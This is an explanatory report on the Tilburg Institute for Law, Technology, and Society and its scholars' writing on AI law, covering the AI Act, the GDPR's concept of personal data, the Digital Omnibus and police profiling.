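# The blog and publications of the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society on AI law

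## The institute, its outlets and its main writers

The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) is a department of Tilburg Law School, in the south of the Netherlands. Its staff study how law responds to new technology, and how it should. Artificial intelligence is one of their many subjects, which also include privacy, cybercrime, competition, intellectual property and the energy transition. Their writing on AI law appears in short articles on the university's website, working papers, reports for governments, books, and *Technology and Regulation* (TechReg), a journal that members of the institute founded in 2019.

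TILT dates from 1994. In its annual report for 2021 and 2022, TILT (2023) said its researchers came from more than 25 countries and worked across law, philosophy, social science, public administration and management science. This mix shows in work such as the handbook on keeping AI systems from discriminating, commissioned by the Dutch interior ministry. Three TILT researchers wrote it with colleagues from two other universities and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, and it covers technical and organisational conditions as well as legal ones.

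The institute grew from about 30 staff in 2016, according to its job advertisement *Assistant Professorship in Data Ethics, Law, and Policy* (2016), to about 80 in 2021. The annual report uses the 2021 figure once for "researchers" and once for "members of staff", so the number of scholars may be a little lower. Ronald Leenes, who led the department for seven and a half years, wrote in the same report that one head and one managing director could no longer run a group of that size. The department set up three research teams in 2021, and Saskia Lavrijssen, who works on energy regulation, succeeded Leenes in February 2022.

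According to *Tilburg University*, a profile on the European research platform EU-Citizen.Science, TILT merged in 2019 with TILEC, the university's law and economics centre, to form a department of Law, Technology, Markets, and Society. Either the merger did not last or it was never complete. The annual report for 2021–2022 uses the name TILT for the department, and in 2026 the university's research portal still listed TILT and TILEC as separate affiliations, and some scholars held both. The longer name still appears in Leenes's address on Technology and Regulation's *Contact* page.

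The three teams share one research programme, "Regulating Socio-Technical Change". Sociotechnical change is change in what people do and how they relate to one another when a technology comes into use, rather than the technology itself. For example, a shop might start turning customers away because face-recognition software flags them. The programme distinguishes two ways such change affects law. It can unsettle existing rules, as self-driving cars unsettle the rules on liability. Regulators can also use the technology themselves, for instance by making regulatory decisions with AI.

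The programme's next questions are what the challenges for regulation are, how to regulate, and who the main actors are and should be. The governance team studies power and institutions. The fundamental rights team studies privacy, data protection, cybercrime and the effect of AI on rights, while the competition and innovation team studies digital and energy markets. The programme is about the closest TILT comes to an institutional position on AI law, but it consists of questions, which scholars answer under their own names.

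### The "TILT blog"

Tilburg University's *Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT)* page links to news, a newsletter and events but not to a blog, although the university's economics school has a blog page, *TiSEM Blogs*. A reader might use "the TILT blog" to mean the institute's scattered news items and short web articles.

News items make up the larger part of the material, with thirty in Tilburg University's *TILT news* from June 2021 to April 2024. About six touch on AI. Eight present the work of a doctoral candidate, often shortly before the defence, and most of the rest announce prizes, grants and appointments. "Disruptive AI calls for a disruptive legal response", of 4 March 2024, introduces *Regulating the Synthetic Society*, a book by the TILT scholar Bart van der Sloot on how to regulate generative AI. An item of 16 April 2024 argues that regulation of generative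 AI and algorithms focuses too much on the technology and too little on its users, who are never entirely predictable. An item of 25 May 2022 reports that in certain cases a computer can draft a court decision on its own, but that human judges still add something it cannot.

Most of these items refer to the scholar in the third person and read as if a communications office wrote them. For anyone quoting them, this matters because the wording may not be the scholar's own, and a headline may make a stronger claim than the book it describes.

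The researchers have written other web articles. Tilburg University's *Media contributions* lists "How to move from regulating human behavior to regulating data" by Manos Roussos, dated 10 June 2025. Konrad Borowicz, an assistant professor at TILT, wrote one the same year on a European financial data space, a common framework for sharing financial data. Both have longer counterparts. Roussos's article has nearly the same title as *From regulating human behaviour to regulating data*, a book from Open Press Tilburg University that grew out of a research programme on what happens to regulation when automated systems shape or replace human decisions. Borowicz had already published *The data quality problem in the European financial data space* (2024), a twenty-page journal article. Short web articles like these are not peer reviewed, so the longer text is better to check when an argument matters.

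### Papers, reports, the journal and the conference

TILT has a series of working papers on law and technology. These are early versions of scholarly texts, which colleagues can read and criticise before a journal accepts them and usually before any outside reviewer has seen them. Tilburg University's *Publications TILT* page links to the series as "discussion papers" and lists ten recent works from 2024, ranging from doctoral theses to an article on ChatGPT in recruitment for a Dutch personnel journal. Five of the ten are in Dutch, several of them in magazines for lawyers and other professionals, so someone who reads only English misses a fair part of the institute's writing for practitioners.

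Some of the institute's reports are commissioned by clients, who set the question and pay for the research. Tilburg University's *Impact TILT* page lists the European Commission, the European Parliament, the Council of Europe and two Dutch authorities among the clients for reports from 2021 and 2022. The July 2022 report for the Parliament covered fair ways of governing data and AI. Another regular client is the WODC, the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, which commissioned studies of deepfakes and of the concept of personal data. The researchers who sign a report are responsible for its conclusions, but the choice of topic is partly the client's, so a series of reports on one subject may reflect a ministry's concerns as much as the institute's.

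Leenes founded *Technology and Regulation* (TechReg) with the help of colleagues and is its editor-in-chief. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The journal publishes articles online on a rolling basis rather than in issues, and anyone can read them for free. Its *About the Journal* page invites work from academics and practitioners, including policy makers, and defines regulation broadly to include markets, social norms and the design of technology as well as law.

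TILT hosts TechReg, but an outsider's article in the journal does not represent TILT's position. The author is responsible for the argument, and reviewers can judge it good enough to publish while disagreeing with it. Many of the people who run the journal also work elsewhere. Technology and Regulation's *Editorial Team* page lists eleven editors under Leenes, five of whom have posts at other universities. Nearly all of the eighteen editorial board members hold or held posts at other universities, and Bert-Jaap Koops is the only one from Tilburg. TILT's own scholars publish much of their work in other journals.

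The institute's conference, TILTing Perspectives, brings in still more outsiders. It is nominally held every two years, but the seventh edition took place in May 2021, entirely online, and the eighth in July 2024, for TILT's thirtieth anniversary. According to Mendis, Bassini and colleagues (2025), in *TILTing 2024 Special Issue introduction*, the organisers divided the 2024 edition into six tracks under Tilburg leaders. One track covered AI and data protection, and another covered AI as a power that makes knowledge in the "majority worlds", roughly the countries outside the rich West. A special issue of TechReg followed in June 2025.

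The latest edition ran in Tilburg from 17 to 19 June 2026, under the theme "Between Values and Innovation: Tech Governance in a Multicentric World". In the call for participation, Technology and Regulation's *TILTing 2026* (2026), the organisers asked whether a society can uphold its values when others shape the architecture of its digital world. EasyChair's *TILTING 2026* programme lists keynotes by Benjamin Farrand, Gloria González Fuster, Michael Veale and, by remote link, Anu Bradford, all from other universities. Sessions covered the harms of AI, digital sovereignty and platform regulation, and Tilburg University's *TILTing Perspectives 2026* entry lists another, on 19 June, on the regulatory governance of AI. The organisers choose the theme and the tracks, so the programme is decent evidence of what interests TILT, but poor evidence of what its members believe.

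### The main writers

Thirteen scholars matter most for the Tilburg writing on AI law.

- Ronald Leenes is a full professor who writes on when a new technology needs new law. ScholarLink's *Dr. Ronald Leenes* profile also gives him as academic director of the master's programme in law and technology.
- Eleni Kosta is full professor of Technology Law and Human Rights, according to Tilburg University. She works on privacy, data protection and AI, and wrote her doctorate on consent.
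- Linnet Taylor became Professor of International Data Governance in October 2021. Her subject is data justice, which asks whether data systems represent and treat people fairly, beyond whether they keep people's privacy.
- Bart van der Sloot, an associate professor trained in philosophy and law, writes on privacy and on synthetic media. CPDP's *Bart van der Sloot* page, from an annual privacy conference, names him as editor-in-chief of the *European Data Protection Law Review*.
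- Esther Keymolen has been Professor of Digital Technology Regulation since April 2022 and works on what responsibility and trustworthiness mean in law.
- Inge Graef is associate professor of competition law and belongs to both TILT and TILEC, according to Competition Policy International's *Inge Graef* page. A vacancy notice of February 2026 on AcademicTransfer gives her as Vice Dean for Research.
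- Corien Prins is a professor of law and digitalisation whom the university has also made a University Professor, as Univers, its newspaper, reported. In 2017 she became chair of the WRR, a council that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy.
- Lokke Moerel comments on cybersecurity risks and EU cybersecurity law.
- Irene Kamara took her doctorate in 2021 on technical standards in data protection law. In 2022 she joined a group that advises the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.
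- Marco Bassini is an assistant professor. He leads RetrAIn, a project on constitutional rights and generative AI that Tilburg University dates from July 2024 to June 2027.
- Merel Noorman, an assistant professor, studied AI and the sociology of science. ScholarLink's *Dr. Merel Noorman* profile describes her current work as being on AI and democracy.
- Sabrina Kutscher writes on what the EU's AI Act changes in the regulation of AI.
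- Francien Dechesne holds an endowed chair on the responsible use of AI in justice and security. Leiden University (2025) reported that the WODC funds the chair, which sits between TILT and Tilburg's department of Cognitive Science and AI, and that Dechesne keeps her post at Leiden.

Prins, Kosta, Taylor and Keymolen also take part in The Algorithmic Society, a ten-year programme of five Dutch universities in which Tilburg is responsible for the part on the judiciary. The government awarded the programme 21.3 million euros in 2022.

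Some people associated with Tilburg have left. Nadezhda Purtova, known for her work on the concept of personal data, is now at Utrecht, and Leonie Reins is at Erasmus University. Kees Stuurman, who worked mostly on technical standards and AI in his last years at TILT, gave his farewell lecture in 2022.

### The two laws at the centre

Much of this writing is about the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which came into effect in August 2024, according to Radboud University's *AI Act* page. The Act resembles product-safety law, with duties that grow with the risk a system poses in its intended use. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Before a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, can go on the market, its provider must manage the risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider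 is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. Some systems are subject to transparency duties, so that people can tell that they are dealing with a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build their products. Most other systems face few specific duties. The obligations take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

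The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older, having applied since May 2018, and is based on data instead of risk. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to use such data, the "controller", needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent. The controller must also have a specific purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires, and keep the data accurate and secure. People have rights against the controller, including the right to see and correct their data and, in some cases, to transfer them to another service. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by a machine that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. National authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover,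 whichever is higher. Both laws apply to an AI system that handles personal data, so a firm that uses one to rank job applicants must comply with both.

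## When a new technology needs new law, and what the AI Act changes

When the AI Act came into effect in 2024, the GDPR had already applied for six years to firms that rank job applicants with software. Whether those firms needed a second law is the kind of question at the centre of *Regulating the new*, a textbook by TILT's former head. Leenes (2026) advises regulators to understand the change first, then read the existing law, and only then consider writing more.

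The change in question is sociotechnical. Leenes uses the railway as an example. The first locomotive was clumsy, but railways let national monopolies replace local businesses, and trains required a uniform time, which towns had not had before. Railway companies serving the same city each kept their own time, so Buffalo at one point had three times and Pittsburgh six. A regulatory disconnect arises when existing rules no longer deal satisfactorily with what people do, or are about to do. Driverless cars may create one, since an international convention on road traffic assumes that a car has a driver.

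### The case for trying old law first

Leenes argues that law mostly governs what people do with a technology, and that the reason to regulate is harm or risk. Methane from cattle and a spreading virus call for regulation with no machine involved, so the reason cannot be the mere presence of a technology. Old law can also cope with major changes in society, as contract and tort (the law on compensating people for wrongs) have done since Roman times. People who ask for new rules often want particular ones. Google's head of self-driving cars asked the US Congress in 2016 for a single national framework, and Uber supported state rules on ride-hailing. Leenes remarks that such companies want regulation that works to their advantage. A regulator should therefore test any call for new law against the law already in place.

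The weakest premise is that existing law is sturdy. Contract law can survive for two thousand years while legislators keep adding statutes to it, and they added new rules in Leenes's own cases too. Almost every US state now has a ride-hailing statute, and the EU has had approval rules for automated driving systems since 2022. He replies that the existence of new rules does not show that they were needed. That is fair, but the survival of contract law does not show that they were unnecessary.

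Leenes's copyright example is weaker than he suggests. Artists have called for new laws against AI companies that copy their work from the internet. In response, Leenes cites *Andy Warhol Foundation v Goldsmith*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in May 2023 that the foundation's licensing of Warhol's image of the musician Prince was not fair use of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. He finds it telling that the court applied ordinary copyright doctrine and needed no rule specific to AI. But the case didn't involve AI, since Warhol made the image in the 1980s from a single photograph. The ruling shows that courts can use existing doctrine to settle a dispute over one picture based on another. It leaves open whether they can do the same for a system trained on millions of pictures.

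### The model, step by step

Leenes turns the advice into a procedure, the "TechReg model", which happens to share the journal's short name. It runs roughly as follows.

1. **Trigger.** Something new unsettles an existing practice. It is usually a technology, although a note on Leenes's diagram allows for "anything, really".
2. **Context.** The regulator asks what the technology is for, who uses it, who is promoting it and how they make money.
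3. **Issue.** The regulator works out what the harm or risk is and who bears it, with help from ethical theory. Framing matters here. Someone who thinks of online shopping as "e-commerce" may miss that the rules on distance selling already cover it.
4. **Gap analysis.** The regulator compares the issue with existing law. A rule may be missing or out of date, it may have unintended effects, or nobody may be enforcing it.
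5. **Justification.** Finding a gap does not settle whether to act. Good reasons include market failure, harm to rights, injustice and a wish for democratic control.
6. **Posture and instruments.** Society can hold a technology back until someone shows that it is safe, or let it run and repair the damage later. The regulator then chooses among eight kinds of instrument: command, competition, contract, consensus, communication, code, claims and compensation.
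7. **Legitimacy.** The right body has to act in the right way, and the people bound by the result have to regard it as worth obeying.

Legislation appears only at the sixth step, as one tool among several, but many debates about AI start with it. Leenes (2019) called this habit the "flawed law syndrome" in *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, the journal's opening article. People with this syndrome decide that the law is defective before they understand the technology, and often bring a draft of its replacement.

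### The law of the horse

The 2019 article links the question to an older debate. At a 1996 Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, the judge Frank Easterbrook said the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". He argued that although courts have decided many cases about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, students learn more from the general rules on sales and injuries. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied that cyberspace did teach something general, namely that "code", the hardware and software of the internet, controls behaviour much as law does. Leenes thinks Lessig never quite rebutted Easterbrook's argument. Leenes instead defends the field by saying that it also studies how to regulate, which takes philosophers and economists as well as lawyers.

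Easterbrook and the later Leenes would both have a lawyer start with the general rules, but Leenes expects those rules to fail sometimes. The 2019 article shows how through a series of Dutch criminal cases. In 1921 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a dentist who tampered with his electricity meter had stolen a "good", a word that until then had meant something one could pick up. The court said yes, because electricity has value and a person can control and transfer it. In 1982 it treated money in a bank account the same way. A lower court extended the word to computer data in 1983. The Supreme Court recognised this as a mistake in two cases in 1995 and 1996, because a robber who forces someone to reveal a PIN code gets a copy, and the victim still has the code. In 2012 the court considered the case of a player of the online game Runescape whom attackers had forced to hand over a virtual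 mask and amulet. It held that these were goods, even though they were data, because only one player could have them at a time.

This history is better evidence than the Warhol case, and it supports both sides. The courts absorbed electricity and bank money without any new statute. But they took more than a decade to distinguish copying data from taking it, and by then parliament had already amended the criminal code. Courts must still decide case by case whether particular data are more like a mask or a PIN code.

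### When the law's picture of people or firms is wrong

A gap analysis can also go wrong if it considers only the text of the law. Esther Keymolen argued in her inaugural lecture of April 2024 that rules on digital technology fail when they ignore how unpredictable people are. According to *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans*, Tilburg University's press release on the lecture, she discussed four groups. Citizens accept cookies without reading the terms, so the idea that they control their own data is a fiction. Developers have to turn contested ideas such as fairness into something they can program. Civil servants check their algorithms for discrimination but still meet people who fit no category, and scientists cannot answer questions that belong in politics. Keymolen proposes planning for failure by providing alternatives, checks and balances, and ways out of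 a system that has gone wrong.

Leenes and Keymolen disagree over what counts as a bad rule. Leenes warned in 2019 against blaming a rule too quickly when people break it, because some calculate that the fine is worth paying, some disobey on principle and others have never understood the rule. Keymolen considers a rule defective if most people cannot use it as its drafters imagined, even if it looks sound on paper. Her view seems the stronger one for cookie consent.

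Mara Păun's 2023 doctoral thesis offers a method for finding such mismatches. It borrows from autopoiesis, a theory that systems such as law represent the world only through their own internal categories. Tilburg University's *New analytical framework identifies inconsistencies in technology legislation* (2023) describes three phases. The user first identifies a mismatch between the law's assumptions and reality, then analyses it through three models of reality, which Păun calls empirical, prospective and operative, to identify its consequences. In the third phase, the user combines the results as a basis for changing the law.

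Păun tried the framework on the GDPR's concept of the "controller". The GDPR's drafters assumed that this role is fixed, whereas newer technologies involve many interacting parties. Almost every duty in the GDPR depends on the concept, and Păun concluded that judges cannot repair it through interpretation, so the EU legislator has to act. One worked example does not prove the method, but it shows that a scholar can start with the existing law, as Leenes recommends, and still call for new law.

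### What the AI Act enters

In *The EU AI Act*, Kutscher (2025) takes the new law as given and asks how it will interact with the people and organisations that already have power over AI. She uses the idea of a "regulatory space", which Leigh Hancher and Michael Moran developed in the 1980s to describe the set of public and private actors who share power over an issue. That power can come from law, expertise, organisation, money or public trust. The space around AI was already crowded before the Act, with the GDPR, other EU laws on digital services, national law, and the codes of conduct that AI companies had written for themselves.

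Kutscher used the Act to list the actors with a role in governing high-risk systems, then added findings from earlier research about their other resources. She left out general-purpose models. These are the main actors in her account.

| Actor | Powers under the Act | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Issues guidelines on what counts as AI, amends annexes, picks outside experts | Its own AI Office |
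| CEN and CENELEC, private standards bodies | Write the technical standards for high-risk systems | Technical expertise, much of it from industry |
| AI providers | Classify their own systems and assess many of them | Inside knowledge, money, lobbyists |
| Notified bodies, mostly private firms | Assess high-risk systems for providers | Staff and facilities that few firms have |
| Market surveillance authorities in each country | Inspect documents and source code, order corrections, take systems off the market | Whatever staff and budget the government provides |
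| Equality and other rights bodies | Demand documents kept under the Act | Public legitimacy, but little money or technical expertise |

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have more influence than the AI Act's text suggests. The Act sets broad requirements, which they turn into detailed specifications. Providers don't have to follow these, but if they do, their systems are legally presumed to comply. Kutscher argues that in practice this makes the two bodies "quasi-rule-makers". Large companies can afford to send experts to the meetings, but consumer groups often can't, and outsiders have to pay even to read the finished standards. TILT has a small role in this process through Irene Kamara's advisory work.

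Kutscher therefore predicts several unintended consequences. Developers may design their products to fall just outside the definition of AI. Few firms besides large consultancies will qualify as notified bodies, and auditors may reduce fairness to whatever they can measure. Some national regulators have had fewer resources than others for enforcing the GDPR, and Kutscher leaves open whether the same will happen under the Act. Her most serious warning is that the Act could set back the fundamental rights it is meant to protect, because private organisations would decide what those rights require of a machine. Most AI systems also fall outside the high-risk category, and Kutscher cites on this point a December 2023 newspaper article in which Corien Prins and two colleagues urged the Netherlands to protect citizens from AI where the EU had failed to.

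She also sees opportunities for equality bodies to work with data protection and market surveillance authorities, which have more technical knowledge, and for governments to pay for civil society groups to qualify as notified bodies. She notes that the Commission left a third standards body, ETSI, out of its request for AI standards. Multinationals can buy more influence in ETSI than in the other two, so the Commission may have been trying to correct that imbalance or to limit non-European firms' involvement.

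These predictions rest on a close reading of the Act and on other people's studies, without interviews or enforcement data. The evidence on lobbying comes partly from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The account is more convincing about what each party can do than about what it will do.

### The Digital Omnibus

Delays to the Act have so far made the predictions hard to test. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the Parliament's research service expects the Act to take full effect that year. The core duties stay the same. The transparency rules kept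 their original date and have applied since 2 August 2026.

The high-risk rules, which Kutscher analysed, therefore have no enforcement record. But the delay itself is some evidence for her account of how much depends on the two private organisations that write the technical standards. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, a main reason was that the standards were not ready. The delay does not show that industry has captured the content of the standards, which was her larger worry.

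The other changes do not all weaken the Act, despite pressure from business. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a research project, reports simpler obligations for smaller organisations, but also wider restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and on intimate deepfakes made without consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and give the EU more time.

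### A recruiter and a chatbot

Suppose a recruitment agency receives 200 applications for one job. A recruiter pastes the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for a ranking, invites the top ten and rejects the rest.

The GDPR already covers much of this. As a controller, the agency needs a legal ground for processing applicants' data. Consent is a weak ground because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The agency must also tell applicants how it uses their data and limit what the chatbot's supplier may do with the CVs. If nobody reads the 190 rejected applications, Article 22 on automated decisions probably applies. A quick glance at the list may not be enough to avoid it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. Kutscher points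 out that Article 22 can also cover algorithms too simple to count as AI under the Act.

Equal-treatment law covers the outcome of hiring, whether a person or a program sorts the applicants. EU directives and the national laws that implement them forbid discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. If the chatbot marks applicants down for career gaps and more women than men have them, the agency has to justify the criterion. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the agency must prove there was none. But those facts are hard for a rejected applicant to find when the agency sends only a rejection email.

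The AI Act mainly adds record-keeping and duties that apply before harm occurs. Software for ranking applicants is high-risk, so its provider must meet the Act's requirements before selling it. The agency must assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. An equality body can demand the documentation, which may contain the facts that the applicant lacks. In Leenes's terms, the Act mostly fills an enforcement gap here, since the older law already forbids the wrong.

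Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a business that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A recruiter who turns an ordinary chatbot into a ranking tool could therefore make the agency responsible for checking training data it has never seen. Buying purpose-built software would be safer, which benefits established vendors.

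### If the harm comes first

The obvious objection to testing old law first is that people get hurt in the meantime. Dutch courts took 13 years to sort out the status of copied data, and a recruiter with a chatbot can reject thousands of people in an afternoon. Leenes acknowledges this problem in his 2019 article, which discusses the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody can foresee the need, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Leenes also quotes the legal scholar Brownsword, who thinks that fitting new cases into old categories suits a world that changes slowly.

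Leenes's 2026 book gives a partial answer. The reason to regulate is harm, so a regulator who expects irreversible harm need not wait for it to happen. Leenes cites the ban on human reproductive cloning and the treaties on certain weapons. Regulating in haste also has drawbacks. Kutscher recalls that the EU had to rework its proposal for the AI Act when generative models suddenly improved during the negotiations. Existing law still applies in the meantime, so the agency's applicants already have rights.

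This reply works best for the most and least serious harms. Legislators can ban human cloning without a gap analysis, and a minor nuisance can wait for the courts. Biased ranking lies in between, because each rejection does limited damage and few applicants learn why they were rejected. Their existing rights help only if somebody notices the pattern, and the duties that would make it easier to notice do not apply until December 2027. The case for acting early on harms of this kind is stronger than Leenes allows in his first chapter, and his colleague Bart van der Sloot makes a version of this argument for synthetic media.

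## Personal data, profiling and AI-generated media

The applicants whom the recruiter's chatbot rejected have rights under the GDPR because a CV is plainly personal data. Other material that AI systems process is harder to classify, such as coded medical records, sensor readings or statistics about a neighbourhood. Whoever holds this material owes the full set of GDPR duties if it is personal data, and almost none if it is not. How far the GDPR covers AI therefore depends on the definition of personal data, which Tilburg scholars were disputing before the regulation applied.

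### The law of everything

Personal data must relate to an identifiable person, meaning someone whom others could pick out by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Stored data can therefore become personal as search tools improve. Identification doesn't require a name, so an internet company that shows tailored advertisements to a numbered account has singled a person out.

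Most critics of the definition of personal data worried about how easy identification had become. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, written while she was at TILT, cites some of their evidence, including that in 2000 a postcode, a birth date and a gender were enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans. But her own argument is about the words "relating to". In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, said that information relates to a person if it meets any one of three conditions: it is about them, someone may use it to evaluate or influence them, or its use may affect their rights or interests, even slightly.

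Purtova applied this reading to weather data from Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven. Cameras, sound sensors, wifi tracking and a weather station there fed one database. The city, the police and several companies wanted to predict and calm disorder on the street, for instance by changing the lighting. They were likely to use rainfall and wind speed to influence visitors' behaviour, so these figures related to the visitors. Because the wifi and video data also made the visitors identifiable, the weather data were personal data on the Working Party's reading.

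Purtova expected most surroundings to become like Stratumseind, with sensors recording everything and software acting on the results. The GDPR would then apply to everything. She did not want a narrower definition, because she thought that any data that can affect people should trigger some protection. But she worried that the GDPR attaches such intensive duties to all personal data that nobody could comply, and people would start to ignore the law. She proposed dropping the distinction between personal and non-personal data and working out how to scale the protection.

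The argument is convincing for Stratumseind but less so for everything else. Purtova reasons that any information is likely to affect someone because nobody can foresee what a self-learning system will find in data, but being unable to rule out an effect does not make it likely. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had argued that sound machine learning requires researchers to specify their purpose in advance, which would help to separate data that will affect people from data that won't. Purtova replied that this helps only once practitioners work that way. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023), a commentary on her theory, also argues that the concept of personal data is broad but has limits.

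### Data that changes its status

The WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, later asked TILT how new techniques affect the GDPR's categories. For *The influence of (technical) developments on the concept of personal data*, Van der Sloot, van Schendel and Fontanillo López (2022) drew on legal history, technical literature, interviews and a workshop. They found that the legal status of data had become volatile because companies combine, strip and share datasets so quickly that the same set may contain personal data one second and none the next. A dataset may also be personal for one holder and not for another at the same time. Its category then depends on how much effort a holder puts into it.

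Whether data is personal matters because EU law treats personal and non-personal data in almost opposite ways. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, while another regulation discourages governments and companies from restricting the flow of non-personal data. The same statistic can fall into either category, depending on how it is used. In the report's example, the statistic that 34 per cent of people with a green car have a white couch is nobody's personal data, but it may become personal data if a company then advertises white couches to every buyer of a green car.

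Technical standards for anonymity offer limited protection. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying traits in it appears in at least k rows. When k is 5, someone who knows a patient's age and postcode can narrow the search to no fewer than five records. But if all five patients have the same diagnosis, that person still learns the diagnosis. A second standard, l-diversity, therefore requires at least l well-represented values of the sensitive trait in each group of rows with the same identifying traits. Both standards cover only a chosen set of identifying traits, and another dataset may supply traits that nobody thought to include.

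Van der Sloot and colleagues also describe a tension in the GDPR between fixed categories and attention to context. Whether the law applies depends on a fixed category, but many duties then grow with the risk. For example, small organisations that do nothing risky are exempt from some record-keeping, and organisations must do an impact assessment only when harm is likely. This weakens Purtova's claim that the GDPR cannot scale but doesn't refute it, since organisations need a legal ground and a specific purpose however trivial the data.

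### A company that cannot identify anyone

Pseudonymised data is the hard case for both accounts. Its holder has replaced names with codes and keeps the key separately, so a recipient without the key may not know whose data it is. The Court of Justice of the EU considered such a transfer in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about the transfer, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them.

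The Court ruled on three points in September 2025. First, an opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects. Second, coded data is not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Third, the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it depended on whether the SRB could identify those people, not on whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

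On the first point, the Court read "relating to" broadly, at least for opinions, as Purtova had predicted. The second point weighs against Purtova's "law of everything", since information that relates to a person is not personal data for a holder who cannot identify that person. It also confirms the split status that the WODC report had described, although the Court treats this as workable, while the Tilburg researchers saw it as a strain on the whole system.

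Suppose the recruitment agency removes the names from its 200 CVs and sends them to an analytics firm. The agency must still tell the applicants about the transfer. The CVs would probably still be personal data for the firm, because anyone with a search engine could identify many of the applicants from their employers, dates and degrees. If the firm received only codes and test scores, those probably would not be personal data for it.

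### The Digital Omnibus and the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to identify the person. The proposal's last sentence, quoted in the National Law Review, added that the information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The analytics firm might then sell its list to a data broker that could match the scores to people, and claim that it had never handled personal data. Van der Sloot and colleagues stressed in 2022 that the existing test covers anyone likely to gain access, because each new holder makes identification more likely.

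Supporters say the reform follows the Court. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that reading the definition too broadly diverts compliance money from the risks that matter. The lawyers in the National Law Review concede that the last sentence may cause uncertainty, but blame its wording rather than the idea. Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University objected that identifiability would depend on what a controller claims to know, according to the university's *The Digital Omnibus is a risk for our digital rights* (2025). *Déjà vu in data protection law*, a paper in the University of Southampton's repository, adds that some readings of the proposal largely disregard current methods for preventing disclosure from statistics.

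Lokke Moerel of Tilburg has criticised another part of the package, the changes meant to make it easier to train AI on personal data. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports her view that the changes "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify". White identifies Moerel by her post at the law firm Morrison & Foerster, so this is as much a practitioner's opinion as a Tilburg one.

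A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had removed the new definition by February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The Council's agreed position of 21 October keeps the existing definition and clarifies pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Parliament had not yet settled its position, so negotiations between the two could not begin.

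The Council accepted an exemption that lets AI developers process sensitive data, with added safeguards. The campaign group noyb called the result "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). In November, a coalition of civil society groups, unions and academics was still urging legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

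### Profiling by the police

A narrow definition would matter most where organisations act on groups. Van der Sloot and colleagues describe a shift from collecting data on selected people to recording everyone in a place, and from facts about individuals to probabilities. The effects can be serious even when they are hard to trace to any one person.

Sascha van Schendel, one of the report's authors, wrote a 2024 doctoral thesis on risk profiling by law enforcement. An earlier chapter by van Schendel compared COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely people are to reoffend, with SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud by linking its databases. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in February 2020, holding that the legislation behind it was not transparent enough and violated the right to private life. The case also shows that rights of access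 and correction are not enough, because people who don't know that a profile exists can hardly ask to correct it.

Most police work comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for criminal justice. It restricts fully automated decisions and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned AI that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

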